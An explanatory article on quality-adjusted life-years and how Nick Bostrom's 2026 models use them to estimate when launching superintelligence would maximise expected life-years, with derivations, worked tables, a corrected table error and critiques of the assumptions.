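# Quality-adjusted life-years and the timing of superintelligence: the calculation, its critics and the alternatives

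## What is a quality-adjusted life-year, and why is it used to decide when to build superintelligence?

A quality-adjusted life-year (QALY) is one year of life multiplied by a weight for its quality, where 1 stands for full health and 0 for a condition as bad as being dead. Health economists use QALYs to compare treatments with different benefits, such as a drug that adds months of life and another that only relieves pain. A few writers have also used them to consider when, if ever, humanity should launch superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Such an AI might cure most diseases and reverse ageing, but it might also kill everyone. Both outcomes would change how long and how well people live, so QALYs offer a way to weigh one against the other.

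The term dates from the early 1970s, when researchers wanted an index of the quality of health care. According to *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* (Turner, Chua and colleagues, 2026), the measure was first proposed for use in cost-effectiveness analysis in 1977, and the practice spread in the 1990s. Cost-effectiveness analysis compares what treatments cost with what they achieve.

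### Where the weights come from

The weights come from choices people make in interviews. Whitehead and Ali (2010) give a worked example of each of the two main methods in *Health outcomes in economic evaluation*. In one, the time trade-off, a respondent imagines living ten more years with an illness such as type 2 diabetes, and the interviewer asks how many years in full health would be just as good. If the answer is eight, the weight for diabetes is 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8.

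In a standard gamble, the respondent chooses between staying in the impaired condition for certain and taking a treatment that either restores full health or kills. The interviewer varies the chance of death until the respondent finds the two options equally good. If that happens at a 30% chance of death, the treatment offers a 70% chance of full health, which is worth 1, and a 30% chance of death, which is worth 0. The average is 0.7, which becomes the weight for the condition. A person will accept a greater risk of death to escape a worse condition. Deciding when to build superintelligence involves the same tradeoff between current health and a risk of death, but for eight billion people instead of one patient.

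The two methods usually give different weights for the same condition. In *QALYs without bias?*, Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019) measured three health states both ways, then corrected the answers to account for people feeling losses more keenly than gains, distorting probabilities and not valuing every additional year equally. After the corrections, the differences disappeared. The uncorrected answers therefore reflect people's attitudes to risk and time as well as their judgement of the illness.

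Interviewing every patient this way would be slow, so clinical trials mostly use questionnaires. The best known in Britain, the EQ-5D, asks about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. A separate survey of the general public supplies a weight for each pattern of answers. For the newest British set, reported in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults about 102 health states, using time trade-off. The questionnaire has five levels of severity for each of its five dimensions, which makes 3,125 possible states, so a statistical model estimates the weights for those that nobody valued directly. According to a plain-language summary of the study, the worst state scores −0.567, which means the public judges it to be much worse than being dead.

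A QALY weight summarises what a particular population prefers at a particular time. Anxiety, depression and trouble with everyday activities lower the score more in the new set of weights than in the old one, which is based on interviews from the early 1990s. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund, has argued for the new set partly because the public's preferences have probably changed since then.

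### A hospital example

Suppose a patient with heart disease can expect ten more years at a weight of 0.6, which makes 6 QALYs. An operation would give her fifteen years at 0.8, or 12 QALYs, but one patient in ten dies during surgery. To compare the options, her doctors calculate the expected value of surgery. They multiply the QALYs from each outcome by its probability and add the results.

0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 0 = 10.8 QALYs

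Surgery gives her 4.8 more expected QALYs than going without it. Its expected value would remain higher at any risk of death below 50%, and at 50% it would equal the 6 QALYs she has without the operation.

If a hundred such patients have the operation, on average ten die and lose 6 QALYs each, 60 in all. The other ninety gain 6 each, 540 in all. The net gain is 480 QALYs, and the conventional rule counts only that total. As Whitehead and Ali point out, this rule treats it as an improvement when a treatment slightly reduces some people's health and increases other people's by more, however health ends up distributed.

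Health bodies then compare the extra QALYs with the extra cost. If the operation costs £120,000 more per patient than ordinary care, each extra QALY costs £120,000 ÷ 4.8 = £25,000. NICE asks for this ratio, expected extra cost over expected extra QALYs, in its manual for technology appraisals (2026), because the health service has a fixed budget and NICE wants the most health from it. For standard appraisals, NICE's current threshold is £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, a range its committees began to apply in April 2026. For treatments of ultra-rare diseases, it is £100,000 to £300,000. NICE also discounts future health by 3.5% a year, so six QALYs spread evenly over ten years count as about five. Writers on superintelligence leave out the money and look for the launch date with the highest expected total of QALYs.

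### What the sum assumes

Adding and multiplying in this way is legitimate only under conditions that health economists have specified. Turner and colleagues trace most of them to work by Pliskin and co-authors, who showed what conditions a person's preferences must meet for QALYs to represent them.

One group of conditions lets us add years together. The weight for a health condition must not depend on how long it lasts, so someone who would give up two years out of ten to be cured must also be willing to give up twenty out of a hundred. People must also be neutral about risks to the length of their lives, so that one extra year for certain is as good as an even chance of two extra years or none. These may be tolerable approximations for the spans that patients and doctors deal with. They become much more demanding when the possible gain is a life of many centuries, which few people can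 have had in mind when they answered questions about ten years with diabetes. Risk neutrality then implies that 700 years for certain is no better than a coin toss between 1,400 years and immediate death.

Another condition is that a year of full health counts the same whoever receives it. The field's slogan for this is "a QALY is a QALY is a QALY." NICE follows the rule with exceptions, such as for the most severe diseases. Whitehead and Ali report that most members of the public would give extra weight to children, the severely ill and the disadvantaged. Critics have long objected that the method disadvantages disabled and old people.

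The last condition is that the value of an outcome can be multiplied by its probability. This raises a problem for superintelligence because everyone would share the same risk, whereas hospital patients face separate ones. If a hundred people each face a separate 10% risk of death, about ten die, but if they share a single 10% risk, either all of them die or none do. The expected number of QALYs is the same in both cases. Anyone who thinks the shared risk is worse because it could leave no survivors has to justify that view on grounds other than expected QALYs.

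People who work with QALYs already know all this. The NICE manual says that when the assumptions do not fit a particular case, analysts should provide evidence of this and may present other measures alongside QALYs. Some economists have developed risk-adjusted versions that drop the assumption of risk neutrality about length of life. Turner and colleagues explain that the conventional QALY also treats health itself as the thing to maximise, whereas traditional welfare economics starts from people's preferences. Maximising health is a natural goal for a health service, but it is less obviously the right one for a decision about the survival of the species.

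### The timing problem

About 170,000 people die every day. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has made the fullest QALY calculation so far of when to build superintelligence, cites this figure as part of the harm of going without it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that an advanced enough AI could prevent most such deaths by curing disease and restoring the old to youthful health. Every year of delay would then mean the deaths of people who might have lived to benefit. But a launch could also go wrong and kill everyone, and a year of delay gives researchers time to make that less likely. "Launch" here means the moment when superintelligence is put to use at full scale. Bostrom concedes that there may be no single such moment, but assuming one keeps the mathematics manageable.

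Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want nations to ban the development of advanced AI because they think it would almost certainly kill everyone. Bostrom answers that everyone now alive will also die without superintelligence, though more slowly. Others have compared building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare the decision to that of a heart patient considering whether and when to have a dangerous operation. A better surgeon may become available if the patient waits, but the patient may die first.

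The models calculate life expectancy from the mortality hazard, the yearly rate of dying. If the hazard stays constant, life expectancy is one divided by the hazard. Bostrom assumes the average person alive today has about 40 years left, which corresponds to a hazard of 1/40, or 2.5% a year. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries die at a rate of only about 0.07% a year. If medicine could hold everyone at that rate permanently, life expectancy would be 1 ÷ 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years, and the basic model uses this figure for life expectancy after a successful superintelligence.

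Assuming a constant hazard gives the right average remaining lifespan, but it makes a delay of a few years look about three times as deadly as it would be. A hazard of 2.5% a year would mean 200 million deaths annually in a world population of some eight billion. At 170,000 a day, the actual number is about 62 million, or under 0.8% of the population. Actual deaths are fewer because much of the population is young and most young people will not die for decades, whereas a constant hazard applies the same risk every year from the start.

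On the scale that hospitals use, full health scores 1, the maximum. Bostrom also considers futures in which life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, or better by a much larger factor. For someone already in good health, such a life would score above 1. The weights in those models are therefore assumptions about how good the future might be, whereas the British values are based on 1,200 interviews.

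### Whose years count

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. How bad extinction would be depends on whose welfare counts. On a person-affecting view, only effects on people who exist, or who will exist whatever we do, count. The loss from extinction tomorrow would then be 320 billion life-years, an average of 40 years for each of eight billion people. On an impersonal view, the welfare of people who will exist only if we make certain choices also counts, so the loss would include the lives of every generation that would have followed.

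Taking the person-affecting view in practice means counting only the people alive now. Bostrom (2003) explains in a footnote to *Astronomical Waste* that almost any decision with large effects on the future changes which sperm meets which egg, and therefore who is born. Hardly anyone in the distant future would exist under both of the options being compared. The 2026 calculation uses the person-affecting view throughout and leaves the impersonal view for later work. That choice affects its conclusions more than any single number does, because it excludes the largest loss from extinction, the lives of future people.

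### How the question developed

*Astronomical Waste* had already argued that someone who counts all possible lives should put safety before speed, while someone with a person-affecting view has to weigh the danger of dying of old age against the danger of dying in a catastrophe. It gave no formula for weighing them, but Binder supplied a minimal one in 2021. As Bostrom summarises it, the best time to launch is when the proportional yearly gain in safety has fallen to the level of the background hazard. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, asked which arrival date would minimise existential risk from all sources, since dangers such as engineered pandemics build up while humanity waits. The economist Charles Jones used growth theory in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024. He found that people who gain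 little from ever more consumption should accept only small risks of extinction for the sake of growth, unless AI also lengthens their lives. Jones observed that longer lives are "in the same units" as the risk, which is probably the best short explanation of why QALYs entered the debate. Bostrom's 2026 paper combines these ideas in a series of models that yield launch dates, and under many of their settings a high probability of catastrophe is worth accepting.

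Bostrom expects technical difficulty and competition to mostly determine how long it takes to build a sufficiently capable AI system. He sees more room for choice after that, when company leaders or policymakers might pause before putting the system into full use. He also warns that a pause could backfire if, for example, research moved to less scrupulous developers or a short moratorium became a permanent ban. He does not derive a policy recommendation from the models alone.

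## How does the calculation produce an acceptable risk and a launch date?

In the hospital example, the patient would have 6 QALYs without surgery and 12 if it succeeds, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 6/12, or 50%. Bostrom starts with the same calculation for everyone alive, comparing a launch today with no launch ever. He then lets the date vary.

### Launching now or never

Suppose a launch today would kill everyone with probability x and would otherwise succeed. The average person has 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 after a successful launch. Launching raises life expectancy if

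(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1%.

To bring in quality of life, let m0 be the mortality hazard before launch and m1 the hazard after a successful one. Let q0 and q1 be the quality weights of a year of life before and after. Since life expectancy without a launch is 1/m0, a person can expect q0/m0 QALYs if nobody ever launches. If someone launches today, she can expect (1 − x) × q1/m1. The second amount is larger when

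x < 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0)

As in the hospital case, the fraction is the QALYs people can expect now divided by the QALYs they would have after a success. Bostrom gives results for two lifespans, one with ageing cured and one in which superintelligence adds only 20 years.

| Life expectancy without launch | Life expectancy after success | Quality of life after success | Launch is better if the risk is below |
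|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 1,400 years | same as now | 97.1% |
| 40 years | 1,400 years | twice as good | 98.6% |
| 40 years | 1,400 years | ten times as good | 99.7% |
| 40 years | 60 years | same as now | 33.3% |
| 40 years | 60 years | twice as good | 66.7% |
| 40 years | 60 years | ten times as good | 93.3% |

Doubling the quality of life doubles the highest acceptable risk when people stand to gain 20 years, but barely raises it when they stand to gain 1,360 years, because it is then already close to its maximum.

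Some opponents of building superintelligence think that even a 10% chance of annihilation would justify an indefinite moratorium. By this formula, that risk is worth taking for anything that would raise life expectancy from 40 years to more than 44.4, since 0.9 × 44.4 is about 40. This result doesn't depend on any claim about what superintelligence could do for medicine, so anyone who finds it absurd is objecting to the rule of maximising expected life-years.

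The 97% figure has drawn the most attention, and it is easy to overinterpret. Any very long life expectancy gives a threshold near 100%, with 400 years giving 90% and 4,000 years giving 99%. When a reader objected to the idea that 97% is an acceptable risk, Bostrom replied that it would be "highly misleading" to take the model that way. He meant it to show only that, on the stated assumptions, life expectancy increases at any risk below 97%.

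In the formula, x is the chance that everyone dies. An AI could escape human control and still leave some or all people alive, so Bostrom thinks the tolerable chance of losing control might be higher than 97%, perhaps as high as 100%. He adds in a footnote that x could also stand for the expected fraction of the population that a launch would kill. The formula gives the same result for a 10% chance that everyone dies as for the certain death of a tenth of the population.

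### Where 40 and 1,400 come from

Bostrom gets the 40 years by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from its life expectancy at birth, about 73, and rounding the result. This probably understates the true average a little, because someone who has reached 30 has survived childhood and can expect to live past 73. Using 45 years instead would make little difference, giving a threshold of 96.8%.

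The 0.07% death rate behind the 1,400 years comes from a range of about 0.05% to 0.08% for healthy people aged 20 to 25. The ends of that range give life expectancies of 2,000 and 1,250 years, and thresholds of 98% and 96.8%. Bostrom calls 1,400 conservative because most deaths at that age have external causes, such as accidents, and superintelligence might prevent many of those too. He also leaves out more exotic possibilities, such as copying minds onto computers and keeping backups. But he assumes that a successful launch delivers the treatments immediately and that everyone who survives the launch gets them. After a reader called the number arbitrary, Bostrom agreed that he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily" to illustrate the point.

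### Letting the risk fall with time

Bostrom's second model, unlike the choice between now and never, accounts for the possibility that a later launch would be safer, just as a dangerous operation might be safer next year. It needs one more number, the rate of safety progress g, which is the fraction by which a year of safety work reduces the probability of catastrophe. If g is 10%, a risk of 20% today falls to 18% after one year and 16.2% after two.

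It is easier to do the calculus with a continuous rate, r = −ln(1 − g). For yearly progress of 10%, r is 0.105. If the catastrophe probability today is p0, then the probability for a launch t years from now is

P(t) = p0 × e^(−r·t)

The expected remaining life-years of a person alive today, if the launch happens at time t, are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − P(t))/m1

The first term counts the years she can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies her chance of being alive at the launch, e^(−m0·t), by the chance that the launch succeeds, 1 − P(t), and by her life expectancy after a successful launch, 1/m1. Waiting increases the first term. In the second term, waiting raises the chance of success but lowers her chance of being alive at the launch.

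The best date is where E(t) stops rising and starts to fall. Its derivative is

E′(t) = e^(−m0·t) × [1 − m0/m1 + (m0 + r) × P(t)/m1]

The factor in front is always positive, so the derivative is zero only when the bracket is zero. Multiplying the bracket by m1 and rearranging gives

P(t) = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r)

As long as the catastrophe probability is above this level, waiting raises expected life-years, and once it is below, waiting lowers them. Substituting p0 × e^(−r·t) for P(t) and solving for t gives the launch date:

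t* = (1/r) × ln[p0 × (m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)]

If the quantity in the square brackets is 1 or less, today's risk is already at or below the stopping level, and t* is zero.

The stopping level does not depend on p0, the risk today. For a given rate of safety progress, people who think that risk is 30% and people who think it is 90% should launch at the same level of risk. They disagree only about how long it will take to reach that level.

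The two models give the same threshold if safety work achieves nothing. In that case r is zero and the stopping level is 1 − m1/m0, or 97.1%, as in the choice between launching now and never launching. Progress of 10% a year lowers the stopping level to 18.6%. Launching at a 90% risk may be better than never launching, but not necessarily better than launching later, when the risk is lower.

### The cost and benefit of one more year

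Comparing the gains and losses from waiting one more year gives the same result. If the probability of catastrophe is 20% and safety work reduces it by 10% a year, that work is adding about 2.1 percentage points a year to the chance that a launch succeeds. Living through the year itself adds a benefit worth 1/1,400 of the very long life that a successful launch would bring, or 0.07 points. But 2.5% of people die each year in the model, and each of them loses an 80% chance of that long life, for a total loss of 2.0 points. The gains from waiting are therefore slightly larger than the losses. As the risk falls, each year of safety work removes less of it, and those who die lose a better chance of a long life. The gains and losses are equal when the risk reaches 18.6%.

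At 5% risk, waiting another year would gain about 0.6 points and lose 2.4, so the best choice is to launch immediately. At 50% risk, it would gain 5.3 points and lose only 1.25, because people who die during that year miss a launch that had only a 50% chance of succeeding.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical study of how to pace AI development, has a similar test, in which a pause to learn about safety reduces total risk only if it removes more future hazard than people face while it lasts. The model also allows safety knowledge to lose value as AI becomes more capable, whereas in Bostrom's basic formula the probability of catastrophe can only go down.

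### Worked cases

With progress of 10% a year, m0 + r is 0.025 + 0.1054 = 0.1304, and m0 − m1 is 0.0243. For an initial risk of 20%, the formula gives

t* = (1/0.1054) × ln(0.20 × 0.1304/0.0243) = 0.67 years

or about eight months. An initial risk of 50% gives 9.4 years, and 95% gives 15.5. Nearly doubling the risk from 50% to 95% adds only six years, because the risk shrinks by a constant fraction each year and falls fastest in percentage points when it is high.

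The next table gives Bostrom's waiting times for four initial risks, with one error corrected. The second column, calculated from the formula, shows the catastrophe probability below which further waiting is no longer worthwhile.

| Safety progress per year | Stop waiting when risk is | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 95% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97.1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
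| 0.1% | 93.4% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 16.9 years |
| 1% | 69.3% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 5.9 months | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years |

Bostrom concludes that the best delay is usually under ten years unless the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow. His full table has 49 combinations of initial risk and rate of safety progress. The best choice is to launch immediately in 19 of them, to wait less than ten years in 21, and to wait longer in eight. In the remaining one, a 99% risk with no safety progress, the best choice is never to launch. These counts don't show how likely each outcome is, because they depend on which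 values he put in the table, and he calls some of those perhaps unrealistically extreme.

One reader of the paper worried that the model could lead to endless postponement. If it gives a three-year delay today, it might give three years again when rerun next year with the same life expectancy. But the recommended delay would be shorter, because the risk will have fallen in the meantime. After a year of progress that cuts the risk by 10%, a 50% risk falls to 45%, and the formula gives 8.4 years instead of 9.4. Endless postponement could still happen for other reasons. Bostrom compares it to a swimmer who has resolved to go in but balks at the cold water. The same hesitation could recur at every new launch date.

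### Why very fast and very slow progress both favour an early launch

For an initial risk of 50%, the wait is zero when safety improves by 1% a year, 9.4 years at 10%, and less than one year at 99%.

When progress is very slow, waiting reduces the risk only a little. At 1% a year, a decade of work would lower it from 50% to 45%, and in the model, 22% of people alive today would die during that decade. The stopping level is therefore high, at 69%, and a 50% risk is already below it.

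When progress is very fast, waiting lowers the risk so much that people should wait until it is very low, which doesn't take long. If the risk falls by 99% a year, they should wait until the probability of catastrophe is about 0.5%, which takes just under a year.

Waits are longest when safety progress is neither very slow nor very fast. With a 50% risk today, waiting is worthwhile only if progress exceeds about 2.3% a year, and the longest wait, about 9.6 years, comes at roughly 7.5% a year. Two people may therefore both call for an immediate launch for opposite reasons, one believing that safety research is almost complete and the other that it is hopeless. The second would be launching at a far higher risk.

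This makes the rate of progress at least as important as the initial risk, and nobody has measured that rate. The basic model uses a single constant rate to represent everything researchers might learn. Bostrom later replaces it with a rate that changes between phases of development, and adds safety tests.

### An error in the published table

A reader who reimplemented the model to test a variation found a mistake in Bostrom's table of waiting times. For an initial risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, the table lists a wait of 14.3 years, but the reader's code produced about 31.4 years.

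The formula confirms the correction. For 1% progress, r is 0.01005 and m0 + r is 0.03505. Multiplying that sum by 0.95 and dividing by 0.02429 gives 1.371, whose natural logarithm is 0.3156. Dividing the logarithm by r gives 31.4 years.

The wrong figure is the same as the one next to it, for an initial risk of 80%, so it looks like a copying error. It cannot be right, because both risks have to fall to the same stopping level and the higher one has further to fall. At 1% a year, a risk takes 17.1 years to fall from 95% to 80%, which matches the gap between the corresponding entries, 75.8 and 92.9 years, in Bostrom's table with future years discounted at 3%.

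The mistake affects one cell and leaves the overall pattern intact. But it makes the model's optimal wait look shorter than it is when risk is high and progress is slow, the conditions in which Bostrom agrees that long waits are best.

### How firm is the date?

If the catastrophe risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the optimal wait is eight months. Launching immediately gives 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 expected life-years, and waiting eight months gives 1,121. Waiting five years gives 1,094, a loss of about 2%, and lowers the risk to 12%. Waiting ten years loses 9% and lowers the risk to 7%. Expected life-years change so little near the optimum that giving even a little weight to something the calculation leaves out could move the launch by years.

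In the basic timing model, the launch date is not very sensitive to how long people would live after a success, provided it is a very long time. Even if they lived forever, the stopping level at 10% progress would rise only from 18.6% to 19.2%, and the wait for a 50% risk would shrink from 9.4 years to 9.1. This is because a longer future raises the value of arriving early and the value of arriving safely by the same factor. One reader suggested that a lifespan of a million or a billion years would have made immediate launch the answer in all but extreme cases, but that is wrong in this model. If a successful launch added only 20 years of life, however, the stopping level would be 6.4% and the wait for a 20% risk would be almost eleven years.

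The m0 in the stopping rule is the death rate when the decision is made. The model assumes 2.5% a year, but the real rate is about 0.8%. Changing only this number lowers the stopping level at 10% progress from 18.6% to about 6%, and the wait for a 20% risk grows from eight months to roughly a decade. (The death rate among people now alive would rise slowly as they aged, which would shorten the wait slightly.) The short delays in the middle of the table therefore depend heavily on a simplification that Bostrom made for convenience. The model's logic still holds at the lower death rate, but in this case the advice to launch within a year no longer follows from it.

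### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient who can expect to live only several more months without bypass surgery, and whose daily risk of death is small but rising. Her situation differs from Russian roulette, where a man can stay safe by declining to play and gains nothing of value by playing. Her decision depends on how much risk she can tolerate, how much she cares about distant years, how much better her life would be after surgery, and the chance of a better surgeon. The models include a counterpart to each of these factors.

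Bostrom is right that a comparison with Russian roulette leaves out the benefits of playing and the harm of refusing. But the odds are similar. One bullet in six chambers gives a 16.7% chance of death, and humanity would launch at a risk of 18.6% under the model if safety progress were 10% a year.

A weakness of the surgery analogy is that the heart patient is about to die, so she has little to lose by accepting a very dangerous operation. The average person in the model has 40 years left, so the case for taking a high risk depends almost entirely on how much they could gain. If the gain is only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk drops from 97% to 33%, even with no option to wait.

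A closer medical comparison would be a healthy 25-year-old woman offered an operation with an 18.6% chance of killing her. If it works, she can expect to live 1,400 years. If she waits a year, the risk will fall to 16.7%, while her chance of dying during that year is about 0.07%. Waiting is therefore better for her, and will be for a long time. For someone very old or gravely ill, Bostrom's original analogy fits well. He accepts that the best date differs between people, but the one patient in his analogy stands for eight billion people, who must all have the operation on the same day.

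In a comment on the online version of Bostrom's paper, Jan Kulveit objected that the analysis leaves out the patient's own preferences and has a utilitarian planner decide if and when to operate. He wrote that people want things QALYs do not capture, such as happy lives for their children or a world they can understand. Bostrom answered that the patient would presumably make the final decision, and that analysing the tradeoffs can help inform it. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it does not explain how eight billion people could make such a decision. They would also lack the record of previous operations that a surgeon can describe to a patient.

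### What Bostrom does not recommend

Bostrom limits the paper to "mundane" considerations, which most educated people would not find outlandish. He sets aside "arcane" ones, including the possibility that we live in a simulation, contact with aliens and the moral status of digital minds, though he thinks they matter. When readers attacked his restriction to people alive now, he said he would not argue that it is the correct moral view or the one he would endorse all things considered. He sees it as one component of a more complex view, worth working out separately. He warned that the companion analysis from the impersonal view "might never get done". He also advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

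Bostrom's conclusions are not always so guarded. In the PDF, he writes that it "becomes clear" that our life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon. In the online version, he calls this "plausible", which is as much as the models can support. One reader complained that many of his sentences drop the condition "if only existing people count". For example, he states in the conclusion, without that condition, that surgery is the appropriate analogy.

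Bostrom draws no policy conclusions from the models alone, partly because they assume someone can choose the launch date, and nobody has that much control. Rivalry widens the gap between the best date and the actual one. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic model of a nearly winner-takes-all race, competing developers always deploy earlier than a planner acting for society would.

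Attempts to turn the knob can also go wrong. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways, among them:

- A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause later, when it would help.
- An exemption for national security could push AI work into the military.
- If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, its end could bring a sudden and more dangerous leap in capability.
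- Enforcing a pause might require a control apparatus that outlasts it.

He allows that a failed campaign for a pause could still do some good, for instance by drawing money into safety research.

The severity of these side effects depends on who pauses. Bostrom most favours a pause in which the leading developer uses some of its lead for extra precautions, because that needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he notes that the current leader, whoever it is, is at most a few months ahead. A government moratorium could last longer, but with more risk of bureaucracy, militarisation and continuing after it has served its purpose. A worldwide ban with strict verification might avoid militarisation, but if it became permanent, development could not continue anywhere. He sees more promise in limited agreements, such as the United States and China both suspending large training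 runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle.

For those who want a practical summary, Bostrom offers "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until a system is capable enough to launch and then being ready to slow down before putting it into full use. This comes from his later models, in which safety work goes fastest once the finished system is available to study. The formula for t* does not support the advice, because it assumes a constant rate of safety progress, which gives no reason to pause at one stage rather than another.

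Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper as a vague argument for acceleration, whatever its disclaimers. Bostrom replied that this was plausible, and that the same was true of much of his other writing.

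## How much do discounting, quality of life and attitudes to risk change the answer?

The basic formula counts a year of life a thousand years from now as much as next year, gives life after a successful launch the same quality as life today, and values a gamble at its average result. Bostrom relaxes these assumptions in turn. If the probability of catastrophe is 50% today and safety work reduces it by 10% a year, the best wait stays between about 7 and 11 years in his main examples, and between about 4 and 13 years across all his settings. The changes matter much more for the choice between launching now and never launching, where the highest acceptable risk can fall from 97% to 35%.

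### Impatience

Pure time preference means valuing a benefit less merely because it comes later. Bostrom distinguishes it from the worry that one may die before a postponed benefit arrives, since the mortality hazard already covers that. If people discount the future at a yearly rate ρ, a launch at time t is worth

E(t) = (1 − e^(−(m0+ρ)·t))/(m0+ρ) + e^(−(m0+ρ)·t) × (1 − P(t))/(m1+ρ)

This is the earlier formula with ρ added to both hazards. Discounting works like an extra risk of dying, because each reduces the value of later years by a constant fraction. Setting the derivative to zero gives a new stopping level:

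P = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + ρ + r)

If the risk falls by 10% a year, a 3% discount rate lowers the level at which it is best to stop waiting and launch from 18.6% to 15.1%. The best wait grows from 9.4 to 11.3 years if the initial risk is 50%, and from eight months to 2.6 years if it is 20%.

Those changes are modest, but discounting greatly reduces the benefit of a successful launch. At a discount rate of 3%, a life expectancy of 1,400 years has a present value of 1/(m1 + ρ), or 32.6 years, and one of 40 years has a present value of 18.2. A successful launch then makes the future less than twice as valuable, rather than 35 times as valuable. If the only options are to launch now or never, the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 18.2/32.6, or 44%. At 3.5%, the rate NICE applies to future health, it is about 40%.

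Even 44% is probably too high. Assuming a constant risk of death puts too many deaths in the near future, and discounting makes that error matter more. If remaining lifespans were instead spread evenly from 0 to 80 years, which is more realistic and gives the same average, the threshold would be about 36%.

Bostrom concludes that discounting rarely produces very long delays unless the rate is quite high. That is right if safety improves by 10% a year or more, but with slower progress, his own tables show a large effect. Waiting at least 29 years or never launching is best in four of the 49 combinations of risk and progress without discounting, and in twelve with 3% discounting. For an 80% risk that falls by 0.1% a year, the best wait is 612 years, and under the model's death rate fewer than 2,000 of today's eight billion people would live to see the launch. Since the calculation counts only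 those eight billion, waiting that long is practically the same as never launching.

### A better life afterwards

Superintelligence might also make each year of life better. Let A be the discounted value of life without a launch, q0/(m0+ρ), and C the discounted value of life after a success, q1/(m1+ρ). The stopping level becomes

P = (m0 + ρ)/(m0 + ρ + r) × (1 − A/C)

With 3% discounting and risk falling by 10% a year, the stopping level rises from 15.1% to 24.7% if life after superintelligence is twice as good. If the risk starts at 50%, the wait falls from 11.3 years to 6.7, or to 4.1 if life is ten times as good.

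Improving the prize further soon stops making a difference. As q1 grows, A/C approaches zero, and the stopping level approaches

(m0 + ρ)/(m0 + ρ + r) = 0.055/0.160 = 34%

The same bound follows from a simpler argument. If life before the launch is worth almost nothing by comparison, all that matters is the chance of reaching a successful launch, discounted for the delay, which is e^(−(m0+ρ)·t) × (1 − P(t)). Waiting a year loses a fraction m0 + ρ of the current chance of success, 1 − P, and safety work adds r × P to that chance. The gain and the loss are equal when

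r × P = (m0 + ρ) × (1 − P)

and solving for P gives the bound. At a 34% risk, both sides are about 3.6 percentage points a year. Above that level, a year of safety work adds more to the chance of success than death and impatience take away, and this is true even if the prize is infinite. For a 50% risk, people would still wait about 3.6 years for a paradise of unlimited value.

Higher quality of life also changes the effect of discounting, as the waits for a 50% risk and 10% progress show. The 9.2-year wait is calculated from Bostrom's formula, and the others come from his tables.

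| Discount rate | Life afterwards as good as now | Life afterwards twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.4 years | 9.2 years |
| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years |

When quality stays the same, most of the benefit of a launch consists of extra years far in the future. Impatient people care little about those, so they protect the years they already have. When quality improves, the benefit starts on the day of the launch, and impatient people don't want to put it off. From the formula for the stopping level, discounting hastens the launch whenever

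q1/q0 > 1 + (m0 − m1)/r

At 10% progress, discounting no longer delays the launch if life afterwards is at least 1.23 times as good as life now. At 1% progress, life afterwards has to be 3.4 times as good, so discounting still delays the launch if quality only doubles.

Much of the urgency in these results comes from impatience. When the gain from a successful launch is infinite, each year of waiting causes a 5.5% loss, of which 2.5 points come from deaths and 3 from discounting. If medicine had already cured ageing without superintelligence, people would die at the same low rate before and after a launch. If a launch would then double the quality of life, people who discount at 3% should go ahead once the risk falls to 11%, while people who don't discount should wait until it is about 0.3%. Bostrom notes that launching could be best even if nobody died any more, given enough impatience and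 a large enough gain in quality. Someone who thinks an 11% risk of extinction is too high for getting a better life sooner has a reason to reject pure time preference here, or at least to use a much lower rate.

### Aversion to gambling with years

Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining life or kills them at once. A risk-neutral person would be indifferent. One explanation for refusing is diminishing marginal utility of life-years, which means that each further year adds less value than the one before. Bostrom represents it with a power function,

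u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

where x is a person's discounted total of QALYs and γ measures the curvature. If γ is zero, the function is a straight line and the person is risk-neutral.

Bostrom takes γ from health surveys that estimate how people value different lengths of life. He says that value typically grows in these surveys with length raised to a power between 0.65 and 0.85. He uses 0.74 as the middle case, so γ is 1 − 0.74, or 0.26. Doubling a life then multiplies its value by 2^0.74, or 1.67. Someone with this attitude would narrowly refuse the coin flip but accept a 40% chance of immediate death in exchange for doubling her remaining life. Most people would probably refuse that gamble too, and if so, a γ of 0.26 is too small to describe them.

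Bostrom also tries an exponential function,

u(x) = (1 − e^(−κ·x))/κ

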